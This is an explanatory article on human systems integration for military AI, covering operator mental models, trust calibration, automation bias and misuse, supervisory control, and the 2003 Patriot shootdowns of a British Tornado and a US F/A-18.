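# Human systems integration for military AI: operator mental models, interfaces and training

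## What human systems integration is, and the terms it uses

Human systems integration (HSI) is the practice of designing, developing and sustaining technology so that its users can do their tasks effectively and safely. The term comes from military procurement, where it applies to trucks and radios as much as to software. With artificial intelligence, much of the work concerns the recurring decision of whether a person should act on a machine's output.

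A soldier is watching video from a drone when recognition software draws a box around a vehicle at the edge of a village and labels it "hostile". The soldier can report the vehicle as a target, keep watching, ask whether a friendly unit has anyone there, or disregard the label. The software may be right, or it may have matched a farm truck to something in its training images. The box and label would look the same on the screen in either case.

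What the soldier does next depends partly on a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory primer on air defence, uses the engineer Jens Rasmussen's definition of a mental model as a person's perception of the environment together with a concept of how the system's inputs become its outputs. One soldier may know that the software responds to shape and heat, and that it learned from images of open desert. Another may suppose that it recognises enemies roughly as a comrade would, by taking the road, the time of day and the crew's behaviour into account. Both see the same label, but they would make quite different predictions about a captured vehicle with a friendly crew inside. The purpose of a mental model is to help the operator make such predictions, above all in situations they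 have not met before.

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of the current situation. Hawley and colleagues give the engineer Mica Endsley's three-part definition: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting where they will be shortly. Here that might mean seeing the vehicle, realising that a friendly convoy is overdue on that road, and working out that the vehicle will reach a checkpoint in four minutes. When software does part of the work, the soldier also needs to know its state, including which mode it is in, whether the video lags, and whether it is still searching the rest of the village. A soldier with a good mental model can still lose situation awareness through a moment's inattention. Close attention may not help much if the model is bad, because the soldier will misread what the software is doing.

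### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research from several disciplines, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is behaviour, such as reporting the vehicle because of the label or leaving the rest of the search to the software. They connect the two with a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions as far as circumstances permit.

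Circumstances often prevent operators from relying on a system they trust. They may have no time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Workload (the demands of current tasks relative to the attention and time available) can also lead operators to rely on a system they doubt. A soldier with doubts about the software may follow its label because three other video feeds need watching. A questionnaire about trust therefore does not measure reliance, nor does a record of which labels a soldier accepted measure trust.

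Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe two properties that a single overall rating would not show. Resolution is how precisely trust follows changes in capability. If the software gets much worse at dusk and the soldier's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions and modes instead of to the system as a whole. Specificity matters for the vehicle in the village because finding a vehicle and deciding whose it is are different functions, and software may do the first well and the second badly while presenting both results in one box. Calibrated reliance, the corresponding term for behaviour, means relying on the system where it performs well enough and not where it doesn't.

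### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for mistakes in how people use automation date from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on people working with automation. They define use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can appear as a failure to monitor the system or as biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation.

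Lee and See describe "misuse" as relying on automation inappropriately after inadvertently violating one of its critical assumptions, so the term does not imply bad intent. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. A bad outcome does not prove misuse under this definition. If software is very reliable in the exact conditions a soldier faces, following one of its labels is not necessarily misuse, even when the label is wrong. A soldier who relies on the software in fog, when nobody has ever tested it in fog, is probably misusing it even if the label is correct.

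Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of those to designers neglecting the base rate, which is how often the thing to be detected occurs. In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 vehicles are hostile, and the software flags 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flags one in twenty of the other 990. It produces about 59 alarms, and more than five in six are false, even though each error rate looks acceptable on its own. A soldier who works with that ratio for a week will learn to ignore the alarms, including the correct ones. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more hostile vehicles, and the designer cannot choose a sensible threshold without knowing how rare hostile vehicles are.

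The fourth term, abuse, applies to designers and managers. Parasuraman and Riley use it to mean automating a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people involved, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. The term is therefore useful when someone attributes an accident entirely to the operator's actions.

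Automation bias is narrower than misuse. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, define it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, in severe cases even against contradictory evidence. It produces errors of two kinds:

- **Omission:** the person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. The software puts no box around a second vehicle under the trees, and the soldier never looks there.
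- **Commission:** the person follows a wrong output. The soldier can see a friendly recognition panel on the roof of the vehicle and reports it as hostile anyway.

Kahn and colleagues use cars with driver assistance as an example of omission. In the first fatal US accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had also ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, so the case is not a pure example of omission. Commission is easier to recognise afterwards because there is an output that somebody followed, whereas an omission may leave no trace unless someone later reviews the footage.

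### Supervisory control

The soldier with the drone video still makes each decision, but in many systems the machine makes most decisions and the person supervises instead of operating. The engineer Thomas Sheridan named this supervisory control. According to Hawley and colleagues, the idea came from spaceflight, where signals to a distant craft take so long that nobody on the ground can steer it moment by moment. Sheridan's solution was to divide control between the ground and the vehicle. In supervisory control generally, people set goals and handle the higher-level tasks while a computer directs the process. Sheridan lists the person's remaining tasks as planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result. That learning improves the person's mental model, which they need to plan for the next event.

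The degree of human supervision can vary. Sheridan's scale of automation has ten steps, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the operator. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at step six it does so unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. People often call step five a human "in the loop" and step six a human "on the loop".

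Systems that need an operator's approval and systems that give the operator a veto differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If an operator is distracted, overloaded or unsure, a system that needs approval does not fire, while a system subject to a veto goes ahead. An error of omission therefore has very different consequences in the two designs, although the screen and the person may be identical. Approval is not always the safer choice, since a crew that takes too long over an incoming ballistic missile may lose whatever it was defending. In both Gulf wars, US crews engaged such missiles with the Patriot air defence system in a fully automatic mode that operators monitored. Hawley and colleagues count those engagements as successes, but report that Patriot also attacked friendly forces because it misclassified what it was tracking. Requiring approval also does not guarantee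 that the operator exercises judgement. If an operator approves every suggestion, step five works in practice much like the steps above it.

Soldiers meet these arrangements in several kinds of equipment. The Patriot weapon system has had built-in decision-making logic since the early 1980s. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes newer examples. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, detects and tags objects and people in imagery so that analysts can decide where to look first. "Loyal wingmen" are relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead of a crewed one, whose pilot assigns their tasks. Nurkin and Siegel found at least one active programme in each of seven countries, including China and Russia. Decision-support software combines sensor data and recommends a weapon for a target.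 By 2023 the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting was also using language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, in war games. The models supplied regional and country analysis, which planners used to refine their courses of action.

Language models do not fit the older theory well. In 2005 Hawley and colleagues, again following Rasmussen, separated routine skill and the application of stored rules from reasoning about situations that no rule covers. Machines could take over the routine work and share in applying the rules, but the reasoning belonged to people, more or less by definition. A language model that helps to draft a plan takes part in that reasoning, so an operator can no longer assume that the machine does the routine work and the person supplies the judgement.

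### HSI and its origin in MANPRINT

Designers have to decide which tasks to give the machine, and Hawley and colleagues describe how badly that can go. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts advised giving people the tasks people do best and machines the tasks machines do best. By 1963 a critic named Jordan was objecting that people and machines complement each other and should share tasks. Hawley and colleagues credit Alphonse Chapanis, in 1970, with a third approach, which was to let the machine do whatever it can. This leaves the operator with whatever was too hard or too expensive to automate. The remaining tasks may add up to too much work or too little. If no logic connects them, the operator cannot form a suitable mental model, yet must still step in when the machine fails. This is abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and it happens during design.

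HSI is the attempt to prevent it there. The US Department of War (long known as the Department of Defense) lists seven domains on its web page *Human Systems Integration*. Manpower is the number of people a system needs, and personnel is the knowledge and abilities they need. Training and human factors engineering (the fit between equipment and human capacities) are the domains most relevant to the vehicle in the village. The others are safety and occupational health, force protection and survivability, and habitability. The department describes the domains as interdependent and expects engineers to trade one against another. Removing one soldier from a crew saves money but raises the workload of those who stay. Leaving the software's known weaknesses off the display makes the screen less cluttered, but operators must then learn about them in training.

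The US Army was among the first to try human systems integration. SEBoK's *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, describes the period before that as technology-centred, when projects built the machine and relied on training to deal with the human side. Soldiers found the resulting systems hard to use and maintain, training was expensive, and the risk of catastrophic loss was higher. General Maxwell Thurman asked the U.S. Army Research Institute for a series of studies of the problem, starting with a "reverse engineering" analysis. The institute's researchers observed that the Army's procurement process did not always consider human factors, manpower, personnel and training, as it was supposed to.

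The remedy was a programme called MANPRINT, short for manpower and personnel integration. Middlebrooks (2010), in *An Annotated Bibliography of MANPRINT-Related Assessments and Evaluations*, says General Richard H. Thompson of the Army Materiel Command coined the name in 1984, and dates the MANPRINT directorate to 1987. The U.S. Army's *Human Systems Integration* (2014) says Thurman established it in 1986. According to the Army, the Pentagon adopted the concept in 1987 and named it human systems integration (HSI), and the Army later adopted that name for its own programme. The work is older than either name, as Middlebrooks lists 1,026 related assessments and test reports, the earliest from 1953. Assessments now cover AI too, and the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, lists HSI among its test areas alongside calibrated trust.

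None of the seven domains has "procedures" or "organisation" in its title, though both affect reliance as much as any display does. Kahn and colleagues sort the causes of automation bias into the user, the technical design and the organisation, and argue that two organisations can use the same technology very differently because their doctrine, training and certification differ. Their starkest organisational example is the UK Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters on the output of a faulty accounting system because people found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was wrong. For the soldier with the drone video, the organisation's rules determine whether a second person must confirm a label before anyone fires, how many hours a shift lasts, and whether the soldier must give a written justification for rejecting the software's label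 but not for accepting it.

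## How operators form a model of an AI system, and what a wrong model costs

Suppose the software on the soldier's drone feed labels vehicles correctly 95% of the time on open ground and 60% in forest, and nobody has told the soldier. (All figures about this soldier are hypothetical.) Whether the soldier works out the difference depends on a sequence of steps that begins before anyone switches the software on.

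### How the model forms

Soldiers who have never used a piece of software still have expectations of it, drawn from phones, films, older equipment and what the last crew said. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, a theory paper they describe as preliminary, that much depends on whether people see an AI as an advanced tool or as a humanlike teammate. The system's design and the person's own disposition both influence which view they take. Someone who sees vehicle-recognition software as a teammate may expect it to notice that a vehicle is behaving oddly, which it cannot do. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that, for generative AI, the mental models people carry over from older machines and from human teams are both misleading.

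General attitudes to AI are a poor guide to how people will use it. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) cites a survey in which 82% of Americans were at least as wary of AI as excited about it, alongside cases of drivers who fell asleep with Tesla's Autopilot engaged. However, those drivers may not have been among the people who were wary of AI.

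Some operators then receive instruction about the system. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments with short statements of how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases. The statements could improve the joint performance of person and AI, but the benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could correct an output once they knew it was wrong. For example, knowing that an AI is right 60% of the time in forest is valuable to a soldier who gets 80% right there unaided, but would not help one who also gets 60%.

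The display limits what a soldier can learn from experience. If it shows the same box and label over a field and over woods, the soldier has to notice the terrain, connect it with the system's errors and remember the link.

Early experience can also mislead soldiers. In open ground, the chance of seeing no errors in the first ten cases is about 60%. In forest, the first three labels will all be correct about 22% of the time, and a soldier who sees this has good reason to think that trees don't affect the system's accuracy.

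When an error does appear, the soldier must generalise from it. If the software mislabels a green truck under trees at dusk, the cause could be the paint, the trees, the poor light or some combination, and a single case can't show which. The soldier uses whichever explanation they settle on to predict whether the software will label the next vehicle correctly. That prediction, along with workload and the time available, affects whether they rely on the label.

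The soldier then needs to learn whether the decision was right, and in combat may never find out. Artillery destroys a vehicle that the soldier reported as hostile, and nobody checks whose it was. A vehicle that the soldier disregarded drives out of view. Disuse is especially hard to unlearn because, as Matthews and colleagues point out, an operator who neglects a system also loses the chance to learn how to work with it. Misuse, by contrast, may be discovered if a friendly unit reports that it was fired on.

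Laboratory research has mostly left this step out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decision-making, of which only 6 gave participants feedback on outcomes, and notes that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. When people use several systems, they must also work out which one was at fault. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants played six games with recommendations from several AI advisers, and the researchers asked them in which situations each adviser had been wrong. As the title indicates, their answers were biased. A staff officer who had used three software tools and had to explain a failed strike would face much the same task, with more at stake and less information.

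### When to rely, and the price of getting it wrong

To put a price on a wrong model, suppose that the soldier working alone is right 80% of the time everywhere, and that 70% of vehicles appear in open ground. Over 1,000 vehicles, the possible habits give these results:

| What the soldier does | Correct in the open (of 700) | Correct in forest (of 300) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the software only in the open | 665 | 240 | 90.5% |
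| Always relies on it | 665 | 180 | 84.5% |
| Never relies on it | 560 | 240 | 80% |
| Relies on it only in forest | 560 | 180 | 74% |

The general rule is to rely on the system when it is expected to be more accurate than the soldier in the present conditions. Following this rule gives better results than either the system or the soldier would achieve alone. But a soldier who relies on the system where their own judgment is better, and on their own judgment where the system is better, does worse than with no system, even though the system is more accurate on average.

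In this example, never relying on the system loses 105 correct answers per 1,000 and always relying on it loses 60, so a commander who worried only about over-trust would be attending to the smaller loss. Once forest makes up more than about 43% of cases, however, always relying becomes worse than never relying. A unit could cross that threshold by moving 20 kilometres, even with the same software and the same soldier.

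When there are only two possible labels, such as hostile and friendly, the soldier can also use the rule to settle disagreements with the software by siding with whichever of them is more accurate in those conditions. If the two make their errors independently, the software is right in about 83% of disagreements in the open and about 27% in forest. The soldier should still give weight to anything particular to the case, such as a recognition panel on the vehicle's roof, because the rule concerns expected accuracy on this vehicle, and the terrain is only one clue to that.

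The comparison so far treats all errors as equally serious, which few commanders would do. When some errors are worse than others, the better option is the one with the smaller expected loss, found by multiplying the probability of each kind of error by the loss it causes and adding the results. Suppose that in open ground the software's 5% of errors are all friendly vehicles labelled hostile, with a loss of 10 units each, while the soldier's 20% are all missed enemies, with a loss of 2 units each. The expected loss per vehicle is 0.5 for the software and 0.4 for the soldier, so the soldier should decide alone despite making four times as many mistakes.

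The rule is simpler when the choice is whether to act on a particular label. Suppose acting on a correct label gains *G*, acting on a wrong one loses *L*, and doing nothing neither gains nor loses anything. Acting is then better on average than doing nothing only when the probability that the label is correct exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*). If acting on a wrong label loses four times what acting on a correct one gains, the threshold is 80%.

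That probability differs from the software's overall accuracy. The hypothetical detector in the previous section was correct about roughly 95% of all vehicles, yet most of its alarms were false. A soldier told only that it was "95% accurate" would confidently but wrongly conclude that the 80% threshold had been met.

### Learning where a system fails

Boundary awareness means knowing the conditions under which a system works well, works badly or is untested. Untested conditions are easy to forget. If nobody has tested vehicle-recognition software in snow, the soldier has no accuracy figure for it in those conditions, and may also be poor at recognising vehicles in snow.

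*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on how people acquire this knowledge. It defines a system's error boundary as a function that maps each input to whether the system's output is correct. A person's mental model is an estimate of that function, based only on the features the person can see. Two properties of the boundary should make it easier to estimate. A boundary is parsimonious if a short description captures it, and non-stochastic if that description separates errors from successes without exception.

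To test this, Bansal and colleagues recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. The objects varied in shape, size and colour, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to call each one defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button that supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects independently and could score well only by learning where Marvin failed. Each condition had 25 workers.

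One worker learned piecemeal that Marvin was wrong only about small circles. After an expensive mistake, the worker began overriding Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned about those, and slipped again on a red one. The worker didn't settle on overriding Marvin for small circles of any colour until around round 45. The researchers call the first rule over-fitted because it missed some of the cases where Marvin was wrong. An over-generalised rule, such as distrusting Marvin on every small object, also covers cases where Marvin is right.

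Across conditions, workers scored higher when one combination of two features defined the errors ("red and square") than when two combinations did ("red and square, or small and circle"). Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

The researchers then made the boundary less regular. In some conditions, Marvin erred on 85% or 70% of the objects inside the boundary but never outside it, and the share of workers making the best choice still rose towards 100% over time. In another condition, Marvin erred on 85% of objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, and the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50% throughout.

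Two features of the design complicate these results. The researchers discarded the bottom quarter of performers to remove spam, and probably lost some honest workers who had failed to learn. The payoffs also gave workers less reason to accept Marvin's recommendations in the hardest condition. Accepting one outside the boundary was worth 4 cents when Marvin made no errors there, but that works out to only 1 cent on average when it erred there 15% of the time. Some of those who overrode Marvin may have understood it and decided that a cent was not worth the risk. Still, these workers had a handful of visible features, instant feedback and no other duties, which are much easier conditions than a soldier's.

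Designers cannot tell from a system's accuracy alone how well people will do with it. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal and several of the same colleagues argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight sacrifice in accuracy. In the forest example, the hypothetical recogniser is right in 84.5% of cases overall, but a soldier who knows its boundary reaches 90.5% with it. A rival that was right in 88% of cases, with its errors scattered unpredictably, would leave the same soldier at 88%.

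Newer experiments have tested whether people use what they see of a system's errors, and the results are not very encouraging. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the intended diagram.

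More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one to 24 after three and 21 after five. This drop is small compared with that of someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the observed rate and cared only about average winnings, who would have bid 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 after five. The comparison is rough, because participants now wrote their own prompts and may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's. Whether the failures came on easy or hard diagrams mattered even less. Anthis and colleagues had expected easy failures to put people off more, because a tool that fails on a three-box chart is hard to predict. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 after hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

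They suggest that it matters both how closely a system's pattern of failure matches what the user already expects and how clearly the user perceives that pattern. Pocket calculators, for example, are nothing like people, yet everyone knows what they can do. On this account, users can tolerate an odd boundary between what a system can and cannot do if they can see it. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiment did not vary how easy the pattern was to see. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper from July, likewise notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI errors.

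Feedback may also fail to change what an operator expects of the system. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 7,200 trials, the participant decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials.

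Some of that stillness is reasonable. The usual formula for updating an estimate of accuracy is

new estimate = (*S* × old estimate + successes) / (*S* + successes + failures)

where *S* is the number of past cases the old estimate is worth. With an old estimate of 80% and *S* at 10, one more success raises the estimate to just under 82%, and few people would bother to move a slider that far. One failure should lower it to about 73%, which is harder to ignore.

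The participants who never changed their ratings started about 30 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy, much like everyone else. By the end of a task, the others had narrowed the gap to about 21 points. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged rating need not mean an unchanged belief, because people round their answers and get tired of sliders. Still, corrective feedback may leave some people's beliefs unchanged, which matters for anyone training soldiers.

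### Why AI is harder to model than earlier automation

Engineers wrote the rules for older automation, so a manual could in principle list them, though the automation could still confuse its operators, as it did the crew of the *Royal Majesty*. No one writes the rules for software that learns from examples, and even its developers may not know every situation in which it fails.

Operators misjudge recognition software partly because it responds to visual features where people see objects. Suppose a recogniser learned "school bus" from photographs of long yellow vehicles with a row of windows. It labels ten yellow school buses correctly, and a soldier concludes that it can recognise school buses. It then labels an eleventh, painted white and full of children, "military transport". The soldier's generalisation was natural, and it would have been sound for a human colleague with the same record,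 because people understand a school bus as a vehicle that takes children to school. The soldier could not have discovered that the software relied on colour from the first ten labels, because all ten buses were yellow.

Many recognisers also have no way to indicate that an object is unfamiliar. A typical classifier scores an image against a fixed list of categories and outputs the one with the highest score. If the list contains only tank, armoured carrier and truck, the classifier must label a combine harvester as one of the three, and the screen may well show "truck". A soldier would expect a comrade who had never seen a harvester to say so, and therefore takes "truck" to mean that the software found a truck, when it means only that "truck" scored higher than the other two categories. Designers can add a "none of these" category or suppress low scores. They can also display the score itself,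 though operators may not read it correctly.

Soldiers can easily use a rule such as "worse in forest" because they can see a forest. Real failures may instead depend on the camera angle, the video compression or a texture that no person would notice. Bansal and colleagues use the term "representation mismatch" for cases that differ for the software but look the same to the person. The person sees the software succeed and fail for no apparent reason, so the boundary between success and failure seems stochastic even if the software is perfectly consistent. Their workers found this kind of boundary the hardest to learn.

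The reliance rule also requires comparing the software with the person, and testing may not provide that comparison. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that test and evaluation has focused on the technology's performance and reliability, not on how integrating it with operators may affect performance. Even an operator who knows the software's record perfectly could apply the rule wrongly if nobody has measured how well a person does in the same conditions.

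### Incomplete models and rigid ones

If the boundary is that irregular, no soldier will know all of it, but the reliance rule doesn't require that. The soldier with the drone feed only needs to know that the software does worse than a person in forest, and can reach 90.5% without knowing anything about neural networks.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a report from a research programme on explainable AI, describes an experiment in which participants commanded simulated forces that an AI could control for them. The researchers planted specific faults in the AI. One made it stop attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of units called Marines. Participants with better mental models made better choices about when to switch the AI on. They could also work around its faults while it was running, for instance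 by positioning their units to draw the enemy out of that quadrant. To do this, they used the only thing they knew about the AI's inner workings, which was the condition that triggered the failure. Earlier work cited in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that more accurate perceptions of an AI tended to go with better team performance.

Knowing how a system works can even do harm. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with a writing assistant that occasionally offered ungrammatical suggestions. The researchers first gave some of them an account of the system's structure. These participants understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. This was a small study of a low-stakes task. Perhaps understanding the mechanism made people comfortable with it when they needed a reason to check.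 A lecture to soldiers on how the recogniser learned from a million images might have the same effect, unless it also covered which images were missing.

An expert's model has a different weakness in that it can become rigid, as the updating formula shows. Suppose an instructor has watched the recogniser label 200 vehicles in the desert, 95% of them correctly. A new soldier also expects 95% accuracy, but holds that estimate only as firmly as ten cases would justify. Both move to a forested area, where the next ten labels are all wrong. The new soldier's estimate falls to 47.5%, well below the soldier's unaided accuracy of 80%, and the soldier stops relying on the software. The instructor's estimate falls only to 90.5%, so the instructor should keep relying on it under the reliance rule, and will probably tell the new soldier to do the same.

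The instructor's arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that all the cases come from one system working in one set of conditions. Software that is right 95% of the time would almost never make ten consecutive errors by chance, so the conditions have probably changed and the desert cases are now weak evidence of how the system will perform. A software update can also make old experience unreliable, even if the conditions stay the same. There is little evidence on whether experts behave like this instructor with AI systems. The closest finding in Biswas and colleagues is that ratings were less likely to change when they were already high, but the participants were volunteers with ten trials per task, not people with years of practice.

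## Misuse and disuse in air defence: Patriot, Aegis and the USS Gettysburg

Air defence crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s. Several times they have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, and investigators have then reconstructed what the system displayed and what the crew believed. Like the soldier with the drone feed, these crews had to decide whether to act on a machine's classification, often within seconds. Their weapons, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, mostly do not use machine learning. Engineers wrote the rules that sort radar tracks (a track is the system's running record of one moving object), so the crews did not face the irregular errors of a trained classifier.

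### Patriot's two modes

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot and similar systems as an Army psychologist. Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and ranks threats but fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

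Identification is a separate setting. Kahn and colleagues explain that either an operator or the system can decide whether a track is friend, unknown or hostile. Both would use the track's location, speed and electronic emissions, and its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A crew can therefore approve every engagement itself while relying on the system to identify the target.

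One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once somebody gave Safeguard permission to engage, its computer controlled the battle. That was reasonable in a nuclear war, when tolerance for mistakes would be very high. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

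Hawley's main criticism is that automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing. It had few of what he calls "decision leverage points", places in the engagement process where operators can influence what the system does next. Operators could choose the mode beforehand and halt an engagement, but otherwise they mostly watched. To halt the right ones, an operator had to notice a doubtful track, identify it independently, and intervene in the time left.

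Early studies, in which Hawley took part, supported the view that Patriot's automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for semi-automatic operation, so crews switched to automatic. Patriot's performance against the Scuds is still disputed, but the Army was very pleased with it. There were also stories of close calls with friendly aircraft, but none ended in a shootdown, and the Army seems to have learned little from them. It went on to use less experienced crews and train them less. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

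### The Tornado

A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, which made the battery's own radar the likely target. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide.

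Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. This presumably describes the Tornado, since a battery in automatic mode shot down the other aircraft. If so, requiring a human to approve each shot, the safeguard people usually ask for, did not prevent the shootdown.

A wrong mental model explains part of this. Patriot's users believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army had evidence from a series of operational tests that Patriot's track classification was unreliable, but Hawley found that the results never reached operator training or tactical procedures.

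It is less clear that a better mental model would have saved the Tornado. Even if the crew had known about the misclassifications and put the chance of a friendly aircraft at one in five, they would still have thought a missile was probably coming at them, and would have had only a few seconds to weigh someone else's life against their own. Doubt helps when an operator can check another sensor or ask a neighbouring unit, but time pressure and the self-defence rule left this crew little room to do either.

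### The F/A-18 and "bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers in standby, so that nothing could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The combinations worked like this:

| | Launchers in standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | Does not fire | Fires if an operator authorises it |
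| **Automatic mode** | Does not fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

When the launchers are in standby, both modes have the same result, so operators cannot tell from the launchers' behaviour which mode a battery is in.

The system then showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The battalion's tactical director, who coordinated several batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two shootdowns.

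The director's order was a mode error, meaning an action that is right for one operating mode but taken in another. In semi-automatic mode, it would have done exactly what he wanted. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, in the heat of the moment, what "ready" would do there. Neither is quite a wrong mental model, since in the first case he lacked situation awareness of the system's state and in the second he had the right model but failed to apply it. Better displays of mode might have helped in either case, but so would a simpler measure the Army added later, a setting called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as having the effect of standby without its drawbacks. Under this setting, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement.

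In shorter accounts, including Hawley's own from 2007, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If the longer version is right and the track on the screen did not correspond to a real aircraft, being able to recognise an aircraft there would not have helped the crew. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the missile after launch, when the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The board knew which evidence mattered, but the director had to pick it out during what he took to be a missile attack.

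### What the Army Research Laboratory found

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the invasion. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft. That is 18% of the engagements, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate of the rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%). Ten engagements began with a track that Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile, and nine of those missiles were real. The eleventh began when Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

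In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how this had happened. He suspected a lack of vigilance, and described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

Supervisory control depends on vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention while nothing happens. Hawley argues that people are very poor at this and that automation makes it harder. The operator has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. Long runs of success make checking seem pointless. When something abnormal happens, an operator who has not been controlling the system takes longer to notice it and to work out what to do.

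Inattention explains less about the 2003 shootdowns than the general implied. The tactical director was awake and giving orders. An alert operator who believed that Patriot could not mistake an aircraft for a missile would have fired at the Tornado just as quickly. The team put more weight on "undisciplined automation", its name for what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, and on a culture that Hawley summarises as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

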